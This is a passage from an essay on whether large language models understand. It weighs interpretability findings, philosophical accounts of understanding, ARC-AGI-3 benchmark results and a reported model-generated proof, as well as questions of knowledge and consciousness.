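This is a good reason to take features seriously as a theory of human understanding, but a weaker one to think that people and models understand in the same way. As Block's Martians illustrate, there may be several ways to handle language fluently. Hinton's description of the process is also so general that it fits the network trained on orbits, which gave nonsensical answers about gravity. If the process were enough for understanding, that network would understand orbits.

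Noam Chomsky objects that people acquire language through innate structures that AI systems lack, but two learners can come to understand the same thing in different ways. Differences in what the models have learned matter more than differences in how they learned it. For example, models tend to associate abstract nouns with other words, while people associate them with feelings.

Another common objection is that models invent facts. Hinton answers it well by pointing out that people do too. His example is John Dean, a Watergate witness who did not know that tapes existed and honestly described meetings that, according to Hinton, never took place. A system that invents facts may therefore still understand something, but sharing this weakness with people doesn't prove that it understands as they do.

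### A different way, or only in pieces

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz take understanding to mean seeing connections, and look for three levels of it inside networks. A model has conceptual understanding of a bridge if it connects the many descriptions of the bridge to one internal state. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding if it connects such states into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as the addition network did.

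Beckmann and Queloz think the result is still very unlike a human mind, because a model uses many mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path makes all sports more likely, while another links the name to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. A mechanism that works well can still be overridden by others. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly assessed arguments by their logical form, but mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one step was the absurd claim that all vegetations are institutions.

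People also judge arguments partly by whether they find the conclusion believable. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override such shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things. That describes scientists at their best, but Keil's work suggests that most everyday understanding is much patchier. People and models may therefore differ only in degree. The best example of each of the three levels also comes from a different network, so the evidence would be more convincing if all three were found in how one model handles one subject.

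David Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* sets a less demanding standard and finds that networks often meet it, but that their understanding is fragmented. It says a system understands a property of something if it contains a model that tracks real regularities, is connected to that thing by stable rules, and supports reliable predictions. A list of memorised cases doesn't count, because a real regularity allows a shorter description than the list. One small network learned a ring-shaped surface from numbers attached to individual points in space. Its training data didn't describe the overall shape, but the surface it learned had exactly one hole.

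Freeborn also trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations and filled the gaps between them, but contained no model of an orbit. The second had to describe Mars's path as an ellipse with a few adjustable numbers. It arrived at a period of 687.05 days (the true value is about 687) and an eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, of 0.096 (the true value is about 0.093). The second system did better largely because Freeborn had built ellipses into it.

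By default, networks tend to behave more like the first system. A flexible network can fit its data with a patchwork of local rules. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it often finds a patchwork before anything more unified, and once the predictions are good there is little pressure to reorganise the rules. Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" for a theory made of independent claims, where evidence for one gives no support to the others. The addition network was monstrous until weight decay pushed it towards a single rule.

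Freeborn admits that much human understanding is piecemeal too, including how people catch a ball, play chess or use language. He leaves language models for later work, which would have to ask separately whether they understand language and whether this gives them an understanding of the world. His claim that networks often fail to use a subject's natural variables raises a further difficulty. As Freeborn notes, Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked unnatural only until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Before we call a representation misaligned with its subject, we need to check whether it only differs from how we describe that subject.

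### At second hand, or not at all

In 2025, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell and two others described large AI models as cultural and social technologies. On this view, a model gives people access to what other people have found out, much as a library does. This explains well how a model that has never observed a planet can answer questions about orbits. It also suggests that the model need not understand orbits to do so, just as a library provides access to books without understanding them. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) mentions the view alongside Yiu and colleagues' distinction between transmission and innovation.

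However, where a system's knowledge came from does not determine what the system can do with it. Students learn calculus from other people and can still understand it. In Wu's example, someone who receives a map can use it to find a route that the mapmaker never thought of. The cultural view is more convincing as a warning that a model's success with inherited material is poor evidence that the model could have discovered that material itself.

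Those who deny that language models understand usually point to something the models lack, such as causal knowledge, a body or consciousness. These arguments have force for some subjects. A system with no grasp of causes doesn't understand why a house burned down, and one that has never felt anything may not fully understand grief. But lacking one of these things would mean that models understand *nothing* only if all understanding required it. Understanding addition or antonyms doesn't require causal knowledge, because they have no causes, and understanding addition doesn't seem to require a body either. Consciousness could be required for all understanding, as Bourget's view of grasping suggests, but anyone who denies all understanding for this reason needs an independent argument that the models are not conscious.

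### Using a map and making one

The dispute over borrowed understanding depends on whether models can acquire abstractions or only apply them. Wu explains the difference with two systems that have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both then receive reports about a different set of passages between those places, covering all fifteen possible connections. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference, because both systems would answer all of them identically.

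The same is true of rules. Suppose a device can have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and an unknown rule determines which of the sixteen combinations belong to a category. A system may know the rule "trigger and charge" and apply it perfectly. It may also adopt a new rule, such as "trigger or gate, and charge", when somebody states it. Neither ability shows that it could work out the new rule from examples. In Wu's version there are six possible rules, and six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one. That rule then determines which of the ten combinations the system has not seen belong to the category.

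Choosing examples is a separate ability from learning from them. Suppose two systems learn equally well from examples, and each can test sixteen devices. One tests every combination of the four parts. The other tests a device with none of the parts sixteen times and learns nothing, because all six rules exclude that device and the result is always "no".

| Evidence that a system can | Leaves open whether it can |
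|---|---|
| Recognise something under different descriptions | Learn to recognise new things from fresh evidence |
| Apply a rule or map to unfamiliar cases | Discover that rule or map |
| Learn a rule from a full statement of it | Learn a rule from examples |
| Learn a rule from informative examples | Choose informative examples for itself |
| Keep what it has learned through some interruptions | Keep it for longer, or accumulate more |

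On this scheme, the Golden Gate Bridge feature belongs in the first row, and Othello-GPT's board and the addition circuit belong in the second. The training process acquired the board and the circuit, but that doesn't show that the finished network could learn another game or another kind of sum from examples. *Mechanistic Indicators* makes a similar distinction between "crystallized" understanding, which training produces, and "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle when a new problem requires one.

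Wu's argument does not show that any real model is a mere map user. A network whose weights no longer change might still learn within a single conversation, because its activations change. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give it something new to learn.

### Games without instructions

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In the earlier versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of this year's competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 91.25% on puzzles that were kept private, up from 24.03% for last year's winner.

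ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles released in March 2026, puts the solver in a simple game with no instructions or stated goal, so it also has to decide what to try. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its score depended heavily on what it could keep from one step to the next. In the standard set-up, the model kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other set-up, the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

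| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

How much a score shows about a model's own learning depends on what the surrounding software contributed. Wu distinguishes outside help that supplies the finished answer, help that preserves something the model worked out, and help that does part of the working out. Astra's software mainly preserved what Astra had worked out, so the higher scores are fair evidence of what Astra can learn, and the lower ones probably understate it. The case of Claude Opus 5 is less clear. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 100% when it was part of a larger agent system, and attributes the improvement to the system's design. Unless somebody shows which part did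 the learning, the 100% should be attributed to the whole system.

On an ability-based account, these results are strong evidence that current systems acquire abstractions as well as apply them. They also count against the idea that such systems only pass on what people have written, because no text explains how to win an unfamiliar game that comes without instructions. The evidence is limited, though, because the games are small and follow fixed rules. The notes also last for only one game, so a high score doesn't show that the model remembers what it learned when it plays the next one.

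On model-based accounts, the scores are weaker evidence of understanding, but the notes provide some. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. These rules look like the kind of unified model that Freeborn finds missing from most networks. But they are written in symbols, so they are not an example of an abstraction that the model has but cannot express. They also do not show how Astra's vectors represent the game, since a model's description of its method can differ from the method it uses, as Claude's account of addition did. Researchers could test whether Astra relies on its notes by changing one of the rules in them and checking whether its moves change to match, as others did with Othello-GPT's board.

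### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics is another place to look for new understanding, because a new proof cannot have come from the training text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture is that if a network has no line whose removal would disconnect two of its parts, one can choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

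Such a proof is much better evidence of ability than GPT-4's bar exam result. There was no answer to memorise. A model might also give right answers in an exam while misunderstanding the subject in a way no person would, but this is less of a concern with a proof, where a single wrong step would ruin the whole argument. We would normally say that a mathematician who found the proof understood the problem. On Hills's account, though, understanding also requires other abilities, including explaining the result and handling similar problems, and each of these needs its own test.

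On a model-based account, a proof does not show how the system found it. A program with no understanding could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length, check each one in Lean, and stop when Lean accepted one. It would eventually prove any theorem that has a proof in Lean. Like Block's table of conversations, this program is possible in principle but impractical, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. So a system that finds a long proof in a reasonable time must contain something that guides it towards promising steps. This could be a unified grasp of the problem or a large collection of tricks, and we cannot tell which from the finished proof.

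### Tests and words made for people

GPT-5.6 Sol solved a famous mathematical problem but did badly at simple puzzle games. Freeborn describes two reactions to such cases. One is to ask how a system could solve such a problem without understanding, and the other is to ask how it could fail at simple games if it understood anything. The test conditions partly explain the poor game results. No leading model had got past the first level of one game under official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show the same pattern.

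This supports a charge of human-centred bias. As Wu reports, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against concluding that a model lacks an ability when it may have failed because of some extra demand in the test, and against dismissing a mechanism because people don't use it. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a tester can forget that a model may not. A test designed around people can also overestimate a model's ability, as happened with the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not write in it. Removing the bias might therefore raise some of a model's scores and lower others.

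The opposite charge is that people stretch the word "understanding" to cover machines because they talk. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. People readily see minds even in simple shapes. In a classic experiment, viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear. Grammar may add to the effect, because writing that ChatGPT "says" something casts it as an agent. Experts do this too, and then assume the understanding that is in dispute. As models perform better, they may only strengthen the illusion that they understand.

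This objection is serious for anyone who relies on how a conversation feels, but it is much weaker against evidence from inside a network. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed as the rules require, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to fluent prose. Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of machines may be correct, if each rests on evidence for the particular capacity. Wu's distinctions help here because, instead of reporting that a model "learned a concept", researchers can specify whether it was given the rule or inferred it from examples, and how long it retained the rule.

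### "Abstract knowledge"

"Abstract knowledge" is a different label from "understanding", because philosophers usually hold that to know something, a person must believe it, be right about it, and have some justification. Many of the abstractions in a model's vectors can't count as knowledge because they can't be true or false. A direction for antonyms or for a bridge is at best a concept, and it can't be true any more than the word "bridge" can. Something that could be true appears only when the model connects concepts, such as Michael Jordan and basketball, or follows a rule that produces answers, as the addition network does.

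*Mechanistic Indicators* argues that the addition network largely meets the conditions of truth and justification. On truth, the paper points out that the network's circuit relies on geometrical facts. On justification, it argues that the circuit covers many cases, that the network uses it consistently, and that it reflects a pursuit of simplicity through weight decay. The last point is doubtful, because the researchers chose weight decay, not the network. Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. The circuit has a good claim to it if a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, but the network has no justification if the knower must also have access to the reasons.

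Language models are harder to judge even by the standard of reliability, because the same right answer might come from a rule or from a memorised sentence. Merullo and colleagues partly separated the two by finding and removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a given passage. Much of a model's recall of particular facts therefore seems to depend on different weights from its more general skills.

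Belief is the greatest obstacle to counting these representations as understanding. A person's belief that it is raining can affect what they wear, what they say and whether they water the garden, whereas the addition circuit only produces answers to one kind of sum. An abstraction that a language model uses in many tasks looks more like a belief, and people who accept that knowledge can be tacit could say that the model knows the corresponding rule. For everyone else, "abstract representation" is the safer term because the experiments directly support it and it doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.

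### Consciousness and moral status

Understanding may not require consciousness, but Hinton attributes both to language models. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports his claim that the models have subjective experience and come "quite close" to people in consciousness. Hinton's former student Nick Frosst, who co-founded a company that builds such models, called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree".

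Settling whether a model understands addition would not settle this disagreement. Freire and colleagues point out that people judge minds along two separate dimensions: agency, which includes planning and communication, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Evidence that a system is competent doesn't imply that it feels anything, that things can go well or badly for it, or that we owe it anything. We can also owe something to a being that understands almost nothing. For example, it would be wrong to hurt a newborn baby.

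If understanding required consciousness, finding that a model understood something would imply that it was conscious. But a new proof or a perfect score at a game would not be enough to establish understanding, because we would first need to know whether the model was conscious.
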